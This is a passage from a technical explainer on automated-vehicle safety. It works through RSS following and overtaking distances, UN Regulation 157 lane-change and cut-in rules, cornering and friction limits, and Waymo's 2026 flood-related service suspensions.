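| Hasuo's example | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 70 m |
| Second worked example | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 83 m |
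| First worked example with Elli's human response time | 1.92 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 135 m |

People leave much less than 135 m. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found a mean time gap of 1.42 s on highways, or 43 m at this speed. Drivers usually avoid a crash because the car in front seldom brakes at 8 m/s², and because they can often see trouble developing further ahead. An automated car with good sensors can often see it too, but the RSS distance does not take this into account.

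Recorded traffic may understate how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took the limits for IEEE 2846 from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. Among 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2.0 m/s². Any driver can brake several times harder than that when a child runs into the road. If an ADS used 2.0 m/s² as b_max at 50 km/h, with the other values from the first example, the formula would give a required gap of zero. The campus data describe ordinary driving well enough, but the gap must also be long enough for emergency stops, which three hours of video are unlikely to contain.

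The same weakness affects systems that learn their limits from observed traffic. *SafeCast* (2025) infers braking and acceleration limits from the past paths of surrounding vehicles, partly to reduce excessive caution. This lets a model adapt to dense city traffic, but if nearby drivers have all been braking gently, their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency.

### Wet roads and lorries

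A braking value that suits a dry road can be badly wrong in the rain. If water reduces every car's braking by 40%, the rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5, and the front car at 4.8 instead of 8. At 30 m/s, the required gap then rises from 58 m to 87 m. A car that obeyed its formula with the dry-road values, and did not accelerate while responding, would hit the stopped car in front at about 32 km/h.

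Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues foresaw this and suggested separate values for wet roads, ice and snow. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that no single set of values suits all conditions, and cites studies in which values fitted to average human driving may be too lax in bad weather and too cautious in good weather. To use the right values, the car has to know how slippery the road is before it brakes. If it can't tell, to be safe it should assume the lower braking rate for itself and the higher one for the vehicle in front. With rates of 3 and 8 m/s², the gap is 125 m.

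A loaded lorry usually brakes less hard than a car, so a b_max of 8 m/s² is a cautious assumption when following one. But its trailer hides the road ahead, and if the lorry runs into the back of a stationary queue, it stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. The car behind then loses most of the braking distance it was counting on from the lorry, and needs a gap of up to 115 m instead of 58 m. Hasuo illustrates what RSS leaves out with a vehicle that a comet brings to a sudden halt. Lorries running into queues are a more common case, and a maker that wants to cover it has to make the car keep a longer gap whenever its view is blocked.

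Human drivers already seem to keep longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, as they did in the driving simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026). As the share of automated trucks rose from the lowest to the highest level tested, the proportion of time gaps shorter than 1.5 s fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers were behind a truck more often, not because they had become more careful behind either type of vehicle.

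### Cut-ins and road capacity

The usual complaint about long gaps is that they waste road. If every car in a lane travels at 30 m/s and is 5 m long, the lane can carry

vehicles per hour = 3,600 × 30 / (gap in metres + 5)

At the human average gap of 43 m, a lane carries about 2,270 vehicles an hour. At 58 m it carries 1,700, and at 83 m only 1,220. Moving a whole lane from human gaps to the first RSS gap would therefore reduce its capacity by a quarter, and assuming 1 m/s² less braking would remove another fifth of the original capacity. For a fleet that makes up 10% of traffic, the loss at 58 m is only about 3%. This calculation assumes steady traffic. In real traffic, short gaps can lead each driver to brake a little harder than the one in front until somebody stops. Regulation 157 calls this string instability and requires systems to counteract it.

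Researchers have tried to recover some of the lost space without giving up safety. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) calls the original RSS strategy overly conservative and tests a modified version on freeway driving recorded in Shanghai. One of its changes replaces the assumed maximum acceleration. In the worked example, removing that acceleration would raise the lane's capacity from 1,700 to about 2,010 vehicles an hour without changing the braking assumptions. Certad and colleagues describe a 2020 study in the CARLA driving simulator that compared safety with usefulness across many RSS settings. Assertive driving achieved the highest usefulness while staying within the safety limits.

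Long gaps may also tempt other drivers to move in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 3,172 ahead of human-driven ones. The median distance between the entering car and the one behind it was 7.6 m for Waymo and 9.6 m for human drivers, and most of the difference remained at similar speeds. The cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars were less dangerous than those distances suggest. In 91% of them, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry, and gaps under 5 m were less common than with human drivers (9% against 14%).

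Those figures do not show whether a long gap attracts more cut-ins. The larger number ahead of human drivers is weak evidence, because each recording contains one Waymo and many other cars. Each cut-in causes only a short delay. A car that drops back to restore a 58 m gap at 30 m/s loses about 2 s, so ten cut-ins would delay a passenger by about 20 s.

At 50 km/h, the first set of RSS values requires a gap of 19 m behind a car travelling at the same speed, and a typical cut-in leaves less than half of that. Braking at 5 m/s² after every cut-in would be unpleasant for passengers and alarming for the driver behind. Regulation 157 instead requires the system to restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. This increases the risk of hitting the car in front for a few seconds but reduces the risk of being hit from behind.

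### The car behind

RSS keeps the automated car from causing a rear-end crash, but the car can still be hit from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered adding a duty to speed up when a vehicle approaches fast from behind. They rejected it because the car might then have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one ahead at once. The system could no longer treat each neighbouring vehicle separately, and the proof would need a different method.

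A longer gap ahead of the automated car still helps the driver behind, because it lets the automated car brake more gently. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, 43 m apart, and the human driver behind takes 1.5 s to respond, the human must brake at about 5.1 m/s² when the automated car stops at 5 m/s². That is hard but possible. If the automated car is following too closely and has to stop at 8 m/s², the human needs about 8.4 m/s², which many drivers would not manage in time. The risk may be greater for automated cars, since Alhuraish and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones.

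*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposed a smoother way to brake, originally for driver-assistance systems. The car starts braking earlier and builds up the force gradually, which gives the driver behind more warning and reduces the harm from a false alarm. This requires a longer gap. At 30 m/s, increasing the deceleration evenly to 5 m/s² over one second, instead of reaching it at once, adds about 15 m to the stopping distance.

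## Overtaking, lane changes and cut-ins

A car that catches up with a slower vehicle can follow it at a safe distance or overtake it. If it overtakes, it must also keep a safe sideways distance from that vehicle and, on a two-way road, a safe distance from oncoming traffic. RSS has a formula for each.

### Sideways and head-on distances

For the sideways distance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine two vehicles side by side that swerve towards each other during the response time and then steer out of the swerve. Before it stops moving sideways, each vehicle uses up

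s = ½·(u + u_ρ)·ρ + u_ρ² / (2·b_lat), with u_ρ = u + ρ·a_lat

Here u is the speed at which the vehicle is already moving towards the other, a_lat is its greatest sideways acceleration during the response time, and b_lat is the rate at which it then loses sideways speed. The safe distance is the sum of the two vehicles' values of s, plus a small margin μ for unavoidable wobble.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.1 g for a_lat and 0.05 g for b_lat. At these values, with ρ = 0.5 s and μ = 0.2 m, two cars driving exactly parallel need 0.94 m between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.94 m. Cars 1.9 m wide in the middle of 3.5 m lanes are only 1.6 m apart, so even this slow drift violates the safe distance. If b_lat is 0.1 g instead, the required distance during the drift falls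 to 1.32 m, and the 1.6 m gap is enough.

In the head-on formula, both vehicles speed up during the response time and then brake to a stop:

d = ½·(v₁ + v₁,ρ)·ρ + v₁,ρ² / (2·b_correct) + ½·(v₂ + v₂,ρ)·ρ + v₂,ρ² / (2·b_min)

Vehicle 1 is on its own side of the road and vehicle 2 is on the wrong side. The speeds marked ρ are those at the end of the response time. Under RSS, the vehicle on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. In an overtake on a two-way road, that vehicle is the automated car. Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s and may accelerate at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, after which the oncoming car brakes at 4 m/s² and the automated car at 5 m/s². The oncoming car then needs 101 m to stop and the automated car 83 m, so the gap between them must be at least 184 m.

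Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because they cannot collide otherwise. If being too close in one direction were enough, a car could not pass another vehicle, because it has no lengthwise gap while alongside, or follow one, because it has no sideways distance when directly behind.

The required response depends on which safe distance the vehicles breached last, lengthwise or sideways. If a lorry drifts towards a car alongside it, they were already too close lengthwise, so they breach the sideways distance last and both must stop moving towards each other. If the car closes up behind the lorry in the same lane, they breach the lengthwise distance last, so the car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen on a multi-lane road if every vehicle responds in this way. When another driver fails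 to respond, the automated car must also brake or swerve to avoid the crash if it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else.

The rules are lenient without that last duty. In one simulation by Corso and colleagues that left it out, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car, and the car's behaviour counted as proper because the car was not moving sideways.

### An overtake on a two-way road

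Suppose a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s. It moves out when it is 30 m behind, passes the lorry's 16 m and returns when its own rear is 30 m ahead. Including its own length of 4 m, it has to gain 80 m. It gains 5 m every second, so the overtake takes 16 s and 400 m of road. An oncoming car at 25 m/s covers another 400 m in that time, so about 800 m must be clear at the start. In general,

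clear distance = distance to gain × (own speed + oncoming speed) / (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

The car has to meet a different condition at each step.

| Step | Safety condition |
|---|---|
| Decide | Overtaking is legal here, and the vehicle ahead is much slower than the car may drive |
| Check the gap | The road is clear for long enough, nobody behind has begun to overtake, and there is room to return |
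| Move out | The car is clear of the lorry's path before the lengthwise gap becomes too short |
| Pass | The sideways distance stays safe, and the road ahead is still clear |
| Return | The gap in front of the lorry is safe before the car moves back across |
| Abort | The car can still brake and drop in behind the lorry |

The 800 m is a minimum, since the two cars would meet just as the overtaking car got back into its lane. Adding the head-on distance of 184 m brings the total to 984 m. Moving out 30 m behind the lorry is also late, because the first set of RSS values for following requires 58 m at these speeds. A car that moved out 58 m behind the lorry would have to gain 108 m, which takes 21.6 s and 1,080 m of clear road, not counting the head-on distance.

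When Waymo announced its sixth-generation sensors in 2024, it put their range at up to 500 m. With that view, the car could complete the simple version of the overtake only at about 28.6 m/s (103 km/h), which is above the limit on many two-way roads. Passing a slower vehicle, such as a tractor travelling at 8 m/s, is much easier and requires a view of only 235 m with the same 80 m to gain.

The road often limits a car's view to less than the range of its sensors. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a car nearing the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from as much as 50 m to as little as 15 m. A careful system has to assume that an oncoming car may appear at the edge of its view at any moment.

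A car that is ready to abort the overtake doesn't need to see as far ahead. Halfway through the example, finishing would take another 8 s and 400 m of clear road. Braking at 5 m/s² to 15 m/s and dropping back until the car was 10 m behind the lorry would take 6 s and 250 m. Finishing becomes the better choice after 9.7 s, when the car's nose has just passed the lorry's cab and either choice needs about 320 m. A car that could always see 320 m of clear road could therefore either finish or drop back at any point, leaving aside its response time and the head-on distance. But it would rely on nobody closing the gap behind the lorry, and on hard braking on the wrong side of the road.

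The plan also has to change as traffic changes. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) tested its planner on a car catching up with a slower one on a suburban road. An oncoming vehicle sped up from 6 to 10 m/s, and a second followed it at 8 m/s. The planner slowed the car to 8.6 m/s, planned an initial path for overtaking, and revised it as its forecasts of the other vehicles became more certain.

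### The Highway Code as automatic checks

Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned parts of the British Highway Code's overtaking rules into checks that a computer can run on a recorded or live drive. They rewrote a clause as a yes-or-no question and then as a database query about the positions of vehicles and lanes. For example, under Rule 163, drivers should not get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. Whenever the car overlaps the centre line, the matching check tests whether the vehicle ahead is farther away than the car's stopping distance.

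Rule 162, which tells drivers to make sure that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead", was harder to translate because the clear distance needed depends on the speeds of all the vehicles and on how sharply the car pulls out and cuts back in. The researchers modelled the manoeuvre in stages and calculated this distance for a relaxed, a nominal and an aggressive overtake. They then simulated a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another vehicle approached at the same speed, varying only the starting distance.

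| Simulated run | Distance to oncoming car at the start | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 m | fail | pass | pass |
| Near miss | 58 m | fail | fail | pass |
| Collision | 36 m | fail | fail | fail |

In all three runs the car followed the same path, close to the nominal style, and the nominal check gave the right result. The aggressive check passed a run in which the cars came within 1 m, because it assumed a sharper manoeuvre than the car made. The relaxed check failed a safe run. An outside inspector who doesn't know the car's plan has to choose which of these errors to risk.

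The second experiment used video of a human driver who began to overtake on a road that looked clear. About six seconds later an oncoming car appeared from behind a slight dip and bend, and the driver pulled back in. Three of the four separation checks failed at that moment. They then switched back to "pass" for a few frames, in light rain and with the oncoming car only a small shape in the picture. A system that acted on every result might have resumed the overtake.

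Harper and colleagues trace the driver's mistake to the initial judgement, which should have counted only the road in view as clear. They also recommend repeating the checks throughout the manoeuvre. Some clauses, such as the advice not to assume that one can follow another overtaking vehicle, concern the driver's thinking, so checking them would require access to the system's internal decisions. Neither experiment involved a working automated driving system, so the results support the method but do not show how well any such system overtakes.

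### Passing cyclists

The 2012 edition of the Highway Code, which Harper and colleagues used, asked drivers to give cyclists at least as much room as they would give a car. Since 2022 the Code has specified at least 1.5 m at speeds up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. German law requires 1.5 m in towns and 2 m outside them. These numeric distances are much easier to program and check than the 2012 wording.

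The RSS values used earlier give a gap of 0.94 m beside a cyclist who rides straight and 1.94 m beside one who drifts outwards at 0.5 m/s. The 1.5 m rule falls between these and allows for some wobble, but not for a sudden swerve round a pothole, so a car that detects the pothole should leave more room.

Leaving a cyclist 1.5 m of clearance in an ordinary lane usually means crossing the centre line. If the cyclist's outer elbow is 1.1 m from the kerb, a car 1.9 m wide needs 1.1 + 1.5 + 1.9 = 4.5 m, which is 1 m more than a 3.5 m lane provides. The car must then check for oncoming traffic, as in any other overtake. If it and an oncoming car are both travelling at 13 m/s, the cyclist is riding at 5 m/s, and the car must gain 30 m on the cyclist to pass, it needs about 98 m of clear road. Without that, it must wait behind the cyclist.

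### Changing lanes on a motorway

Regulation 157 applies only to roads that ban cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, so the main danger in a lane change comes from behind. In normal driving, the regulation allows the system to change lanes only for a reason, such as passing a slower vehicle, and only if it expects to finish before traffic brings it to a standstill. The sensors must cover the front, sides and rear, and the target lane must have enough space or be about to have it. The system must signal, and it should keep the extra sideways acceleration at or below 1 m/s². It must also watch for vehicles two lanes away that might move into the same space.

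The car should aim not to make a vehicle approaching in the target lane brake at all. If traffic makes this unavoidable, the other vehicle must not need to brake harder than 3.0 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind. Written as a distance at the start of the manoeuvre, the rule is

d = (v_r − v)·B + (v_r − v)² / (2·A) + v·C

where v_r is the speed of the approaching vehicle, v the speed of the automated car, A = 3.0 m/s² and C = 1.0 s. B is the time before the other driver starts to brake. It is 0.4 s if the automated car has already been moving sideways within its lane for at least a second with the other vehicle in full view, and 1.4 s otherwise.

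For a car at 25 m/s and an approaching vehicle at 40 m/s, the required distance is 6 + 37.5 + 25 = 68.5 m, or 83.5 m with the longer delay. The rules are looser when the car has to get off the road after a failure. The other driver may then have to brake at 3.7 m/s², and the gap may shrink to half a second if the car is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane. In the same example, 43 m can be enough if the car has signalled for at least 3 s.

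If the system detects no vehicle behind, it must assume that one is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors, at the speed limit plus 30 km/h, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. A car travelling at 25 m/s therefore needs rear sensors that reach about 96 m where the limit is 130 km/h. That range is too short for a German motorway without a limit, where a driver approaching at 200 km/h would have to brake at about 8 m/s² to keep the one-second gap.

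The system may abandon a lane change and steer back if traffic allows. In the 2 s after it has moved across, it must not brake harder if the vehicle behind is too close, unless it has a pressing reason such as an imminent collision.

Real drivers may brake less than the formula predicts. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), which compared driver-assistance systems on open roads against a similar UN distance, notes that people temporarily accept smaller gaps after a lane change.

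### Autopilots that are safe by construction

Instead of checking an overtake afterwards, engineers can try to design an autopilot that never begins an unsafe one. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide driving into three kinds of situation: following a road, merging and crossing. They treat an overtake as two merges, one into the next lane and one back. Each merge has a cautious phase, in which the car stays behind the vehicle in front, and a progress phase, in which it moves across. The car may switch to the second phase when three conditions hold:

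- A vehicle approaching in the target lane could stop before reaching the car's present position, even if it is driving at the speed limit.
- The car could stop behind the next vehicle ahead in the target lane.
- Neither the vehicle in front of the car nor the one behind it is changing lanes.

The proof assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road that doesn't overlap with any other vehicle's. At each time step, a vehicle moves only within its own stretch and keeps enough room to stop inside it. If the traffic starts out safe, it is still safe one step later, and therefore at every later step.

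The first condition requires a large gap. At the braking rate of 3.4 m/s² that Bozga and Sifakis use in an example, a vehicle at 130 km/h needs 192 m to stop. Regulation 157 requires only 50 m behind a car at 25 m/s in the same situation, because it allows for the car's continued motion. On a busy motorway, an autopilot that waited for 192 m might never leave its lane. Bozga and Sifakis themselves give failure to overtake a slow lorry as an example of excessive caution.

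The proof also assumes that the sensors detect everything relevant, that other vehicles obey the rules, and that the farthest visible point on the road never moves closer. A bank of fog breaks the last assumption. The lane-change conditions cover traffic moving in the same direction and set no distance to keep from an oncoming car. The proof's list of safety conditions includes yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops but not lane changes, so its guarantee for overtaking is less certain than the general theorem suggests. Bozga and Sifakis had not yet tried the design in simulation.

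### When another vehicle cuts in

An automated car can choose when to change lanes, but it can't choose when somebody else does. Regulation 157 therefore specifies which cut-ins the system must survive. It must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The clock starts when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. The rule also requires that the other vehicle hold a steady, lower speed and that its sideways movement have been visible for at least 0.72 s.

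If the automated car travels at 30 m/s and the other vehicle enters at 20 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. This gap is just long enough for the automated car to hold its speed for 0.35 s and then brake at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. The first set of RSS values requires a gap of 90 m at these speeds, so the regulation covers many cut-ins that are already dangerous under RSS. For closer cut-ins, a general clause still requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

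*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) objects that the 30 cm line, which also appeared in the draft EU rules, is arbitrary. A car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move about 1.1 m sideways to reach it. At 1 m/s sideways that takes 1.1 s, during which the gap in the example shrinks by 11 m. A system that responded to the first sideways movement would have almost twice the room. The analysis also points out that braking may not be enough when a vehicle cuts in very close, and that the automated car may then need to steer away.

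Simulations support reacting earlier to cut-ins. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) simulated 3,620 cut-ins with several driver models. A model based on Regulation 157 collided in 349 of them, while one based on RSS, which reacts sooner, collided in 266. The difference was much larger on a measure of how hard the car had to brake, which the Regulation 157 model failed 2,481 times and the RSS model 329 times.

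A complete driving system can avoid collisions in cut-ins and still collide with oncoming vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* describes simulated tests of Autoware, an open-source system less capable than commercial ones. Autoware had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, although it overreacted in 81% of them. In 51 cases where an oncoming vehicle strayed into Autoware's lane, 71% ended in a collision. Regulation 157 requires only that a system try to reduce the effects of a collision with a wrong-way vehicle. That may be reasonable on a divided motorway, where such vehicles are rare, but it is too little for a two-way road, where any oncoming driver may misjudge an overtake.

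## Cornering and choosing a safe speed

A bend limits a car's speed even on an empty road, because the tyres have to push the car sideways to turn it. A car that travels at speed v round a bend of radius r changes direction by v/r radians every second, so its velocity changes by v × v/r each second towards the inside of the bend. That is its sideways acceleration, a_lat = v²/r. Rearranging the formula gives the speed at which the car uses a given sideways acceleration:

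v = √(a_lat × r)

On a level road, the tyres can supply a sideways acceleration of at most μ × g, whatever the car's mass, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. In a bend of 100 m radius with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a cautious value for dry asphalt, the maximum speed is √(6.87 × 100), or about 26 m/s (94 km/h). With a coefficient of 0.2, as on very slippery snow or ice, it is about 14 m/s. Most passengers would find 26 m/s alarming in this bend, so a developer may cap sideways acceleration at 3 m/s² for comfort. That cap allows about 17 m/s on any surface, which is too fast for the tyres to hold the bend on the slippery road.

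### Braking in a bend

Cornering and braking draw on the same grip. Engineers picture this as a friction circle, whose radius is the total acceleration available:

a_lat² + a_brake² ≤ (μ × g)²

At the comfort cap on the dry road, the car has √(6.87² − 3²), or about 6.2 m/s², left for braking. On snow with a coefficient of 0.3, the tires can supply a total of 2.94 m/s². The bend needs 3 m/s², so the car has nothing left for braking and starts to slide wide. If it slows to 12 m/s, the bend needs 1.44 m/s², which leaves about 2.6 m/s² for braking. A small reduction in speed therefore restores a lot of braking. A car that uses half its grip for cornering still has 87% of its full braking.

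The car should do most of its slowing before the bend, while all the tires' grip is available for braking. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 25 m/s to the comfort speed takes about 81 m, so the system needs a map or a long view of the road to know the bend's radius in time.

### What the UN rules limit

The figure of 3 m/s² also appears in UN Regulation 79, which covers steering. The 2018 text, reproduced in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018), lets makers design lane-keeping assistance for sideways accelerations of up to 3 m/s² in cars and vans and 2.5 m/s² in buses and lorries. The sideways acceleration the system generates may not increase faster than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second, so it takes at least about 0.6 s to reach 3 m/s².

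These rules are for driver assistance, and are meant partly to ensure that the driver can always overrule the steering. If a bend needs more lateral acceleration than the system's declared maximum and the car starts to cross the lane marking, the system must keep helping and warn the driver. A driverless car has nobody to warn. For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 instead requires the system to adapt its speed to tight bends and bad weather, but the clause gives no figure. The limit of 1 m/s² for lane changes is added to the lateral acceleration the bend already needs, so a car that changes lanes in a bend at the comfort cap may reach 4 m/s², slightly more than a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 can supply.

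In 2020, a group representing the electric-vehicle industry proposed a higher limit on lateral acceleration for assisted steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), the limit would have been 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling evenly to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. It would have applied only when there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4°C. In the 100 m bend, this would have raised the permitted speed from 17.3 to about 19 m/s. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN working group remained divided, and that the Netherlands opposed a revised version in February 2021. The weather conditions were sensible, though air temperature is a rough guide to ice, since a bridge can freeze while the air a few metres above it is still warmer than 0°C.

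### Vehicles that tip before they slide

A tall vehicle can roll over at a speed its tyres could hold. The sideways push acts at the height of the centre of gravity, h, and tips the vehicle about its outer wheels. Its weight resists this over half the distance between the wheels, t. The vehicle begins to tip when

a_lat = g × t / (2h)

A car with wheels 1.6 m apart and a centre of gravity 0.55 m high would tip at a lateral acceleration of about 14 m/s², so on a flat road its tyres slide long before it tips. A loaded lorry with wheels 2 m apart and a centre of gravity 2 m high tips at 4.9 m/s². In the bend of 100 m radius, it would tip at 22 m/s, before reaching the 26 m/s needed to slide on the dry road.

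The real limit is lower, because the body leans outwards on its springs and a liquid load surges to the side. At the UN ceiling of 2.5 m/s², roughly half of the calculated limit, the lorry would take the bend at about 16 m/s. An automated lorry also has to allow for changes in its load. The same trailer might carry low steel coils on one trip and tall stacks of goods on the next, and axle-weight sensors cannot directly measure how high the load sits.

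### Stopping within the view ahead

A car also has to be able to stop within the distance it can see is clear. Courts in many American states hold human drivers to this principle. The stopping distance includes the distance the car travels before it begins to brake.

Suppose a hedge runs along the inside of the 100 m bend, 2 m from the car's sensors. The view along the lane is then about √(8 × 100 × 2), or 40 m. The sight limits in the table are based on a response time of 0.5 s and the braking available within the friction circle at the entry speed. They are slightly cautious because the car could brake a little harder as it slowed.

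| Road surface | Friction coefficient | Grip limit | Sight limit | Speed with the comfort cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 26.2 m/s | 18.9 m/s | 17.3 m/s (62 km/h) |
| Wet | 0.4 | 19.8 m/s | 14.6 m/s | 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) |
| Snow | 0.3 | 17.2 m/s | 12.8 m/s | 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) |
| Very slippery snow or ice | 0.2 | 14.0 m/s | 10.6 m/s | 10.6 m/s (38 km/h) |

Comfort limits the car's speed on the dry road, and the distance it can see ahead limits it on all the others. The grip limit is always higher, so a car that slowed only enough to stay in its lane would be going too fast to stop for a fallen branch. On a single-track road, an oncoming car needs part of the same space to stop. If each car has to stop within half the distance it can see, the dry-road limit falls to about 13 m/s.

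Regulation 157 applies the same principle to sensor range. A system that drives at up to 60 km/h must detect objects at least 46 m ahead, and one that drives at 130 km/h needs 150 m. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s². At 130 km/h, braking takes 130 m, which leaves 20 m, or just over half a second, for the system to respond.

When the road is slippery or the sensors' range is reduced, the system must lower its top speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. With a response time of 0.5 s, a car whose sensor range drops from 150 m to 75 m in spray may drive at up to 90 km/h if it can brake at 5 m/s². If a slippery road limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the top speed is about 65 km/h.

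### People behind parked vans

In a city street the view ahead may be long while a parked van hides somebody a few metres from the car's path. Suppose the person steps out at walking pace, 1.5 m/s, and the car passes the van with 1 m to spare. The person reaches the car's path after T = 0.67 s. For the car to be able to stop whenever the person would get there first, its speed must satisfy

v ≤ 2 × deceleration × (T − response time)

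With braking at 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s, the permitted speed is 2 m/s (7 km/h). If the car moves over to leave 2 m of room instead of 1 m, a pedestrian takes twice as long to reach its path, and the permitted speed rises to 10 m/s (36 km/h). A little more room to the side therefore helps far more than a modest cut in speed. But a child who runs out at 3 m/s covers the 2 m in 0.67 s, which brings the limit back to 7 km/h.

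City traffic could not function if every car had to slow to 7 km/h past each parked van, so RSS limits how fast a car must assume hidden road users are moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin from the worst case, in which every hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any possible speed. They then exclude situations they define as unreasonable, including those in which a hidden road user moves faster than a set limit. For example, the car may assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not jump out into its path. From the "exposure time", the first moment the line of sight is clear, the car must respond to the person as it would to anyone else. If the person came out faster than the limit and the car could no longer stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

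The limits can vary with the place, the rules of priority and other conditions, so a regulator could require cars to expect a running child near a school but not beside a dual carriageway. The automated car must also not emerge from a hidden position too fast for others to respond.

Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since human drivers make it too. But it shifts risk onto children, who are the least likely to behave as it assumes. The proof that nobody collides depends on everyone following RSS, so it gives little reassurance here. A developer can do better than the minimum by making the vehicle slow down where children are likely, move away from parked vehicles when the next lane is free, and watch for feet under a van or a ball rolling into the road.

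### Estimating grip before using it

All these speeds depend on the friction coefficient, which a car can measure directly only by using the available grip. A braking tyre turns slightly more slowly than the road passes beneath it, and engineers call the difference slip. Slip grows suddenly near the limit of grip. Anti-lock brakes detect that growth, but by then the car has no grip in reserve. During gentle driving, slip is often below 1% and also depends on tyre wear, pressure and temperature, so a wet road is hard to distinguish from a dry one.

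Cameras and infrared sensors can classify the road surface ahead, partly because water and ice absorb infrared light differently. However, friction varies within each class. Wet asphalt may have a friction coefficient of 0.7 or 0.4, depending on its texture, the water depth and the tyre tread. Developers can narrow the range with air temperature, weather reports and data from other cars in the fleet. One car could brake briefly on an empty stretch to measure friction and send the result to the cars behind it, although a patch of ice may begin just after the tested stretch.

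A small error in estimating the friction coefficient can leave a car unable to stop within the distance it can see. On a straight road with a 40 m view, a car that estimates the coefficient at 0.4 may drive at 15.9 m/s. If the true value is 0.3, it needs 51 m to stop and is still moving at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) when it reaches the 40 m mark. The opposite error, estimating 0.3 when the true value is 0.4, only makes the car drive about 2 m/s slower than necessary. When the estimate is uncertain, the car should therefore use the low end of the range.

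### Rain and floods

Regulation 157 lets a lane-keeping system respond to poor visibility by slowing down, not switching on or handing control back to the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver on board to take over, but its operator can slow the fleet, keep it off certain roads or suspend service. Waymo did all three in 2026.

On April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down but still drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's recall filing, quoted in KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the car "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads. Slowing is the right response to a loss of grip, but it does not help when the water is too deep to cross. Depth is hard to judge from camera images, which show only the surface.

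While engineers worked on the software, Waymo restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics (2026). It also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to The Next Web (2026). Despite these measures, an empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on May 20, and by the next day Waymo had halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio already paused (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). By May 25 the suspension covered six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

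The timing of a suspension matters as much as the decision to suspend. Waymo paused service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to Small's *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (2025). On November 18, 2026, the company tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet there, but did not pause service until about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded intersection and another that was disabled elsewhere in the city. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams.

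Five days later Waymo stopped Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing early keeps cars out of the water and clear of emergency vehicles, but riders who still have to travel must find another way. It also depends on a forecast, and a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, so the car still has to recognise deep water and stop before reaching it.

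## Emergency braking and stopping safely

An automated car must brake or steer within a fraction of a second when a crash is imminent. It must also stop when it can no longer drive on, for example because a sensor has failed, but then it usually has time to slow down gently and choose a place to stop. Braking as hard as possible after every sensor failure would itself cause crashes.

### Braking or swerving

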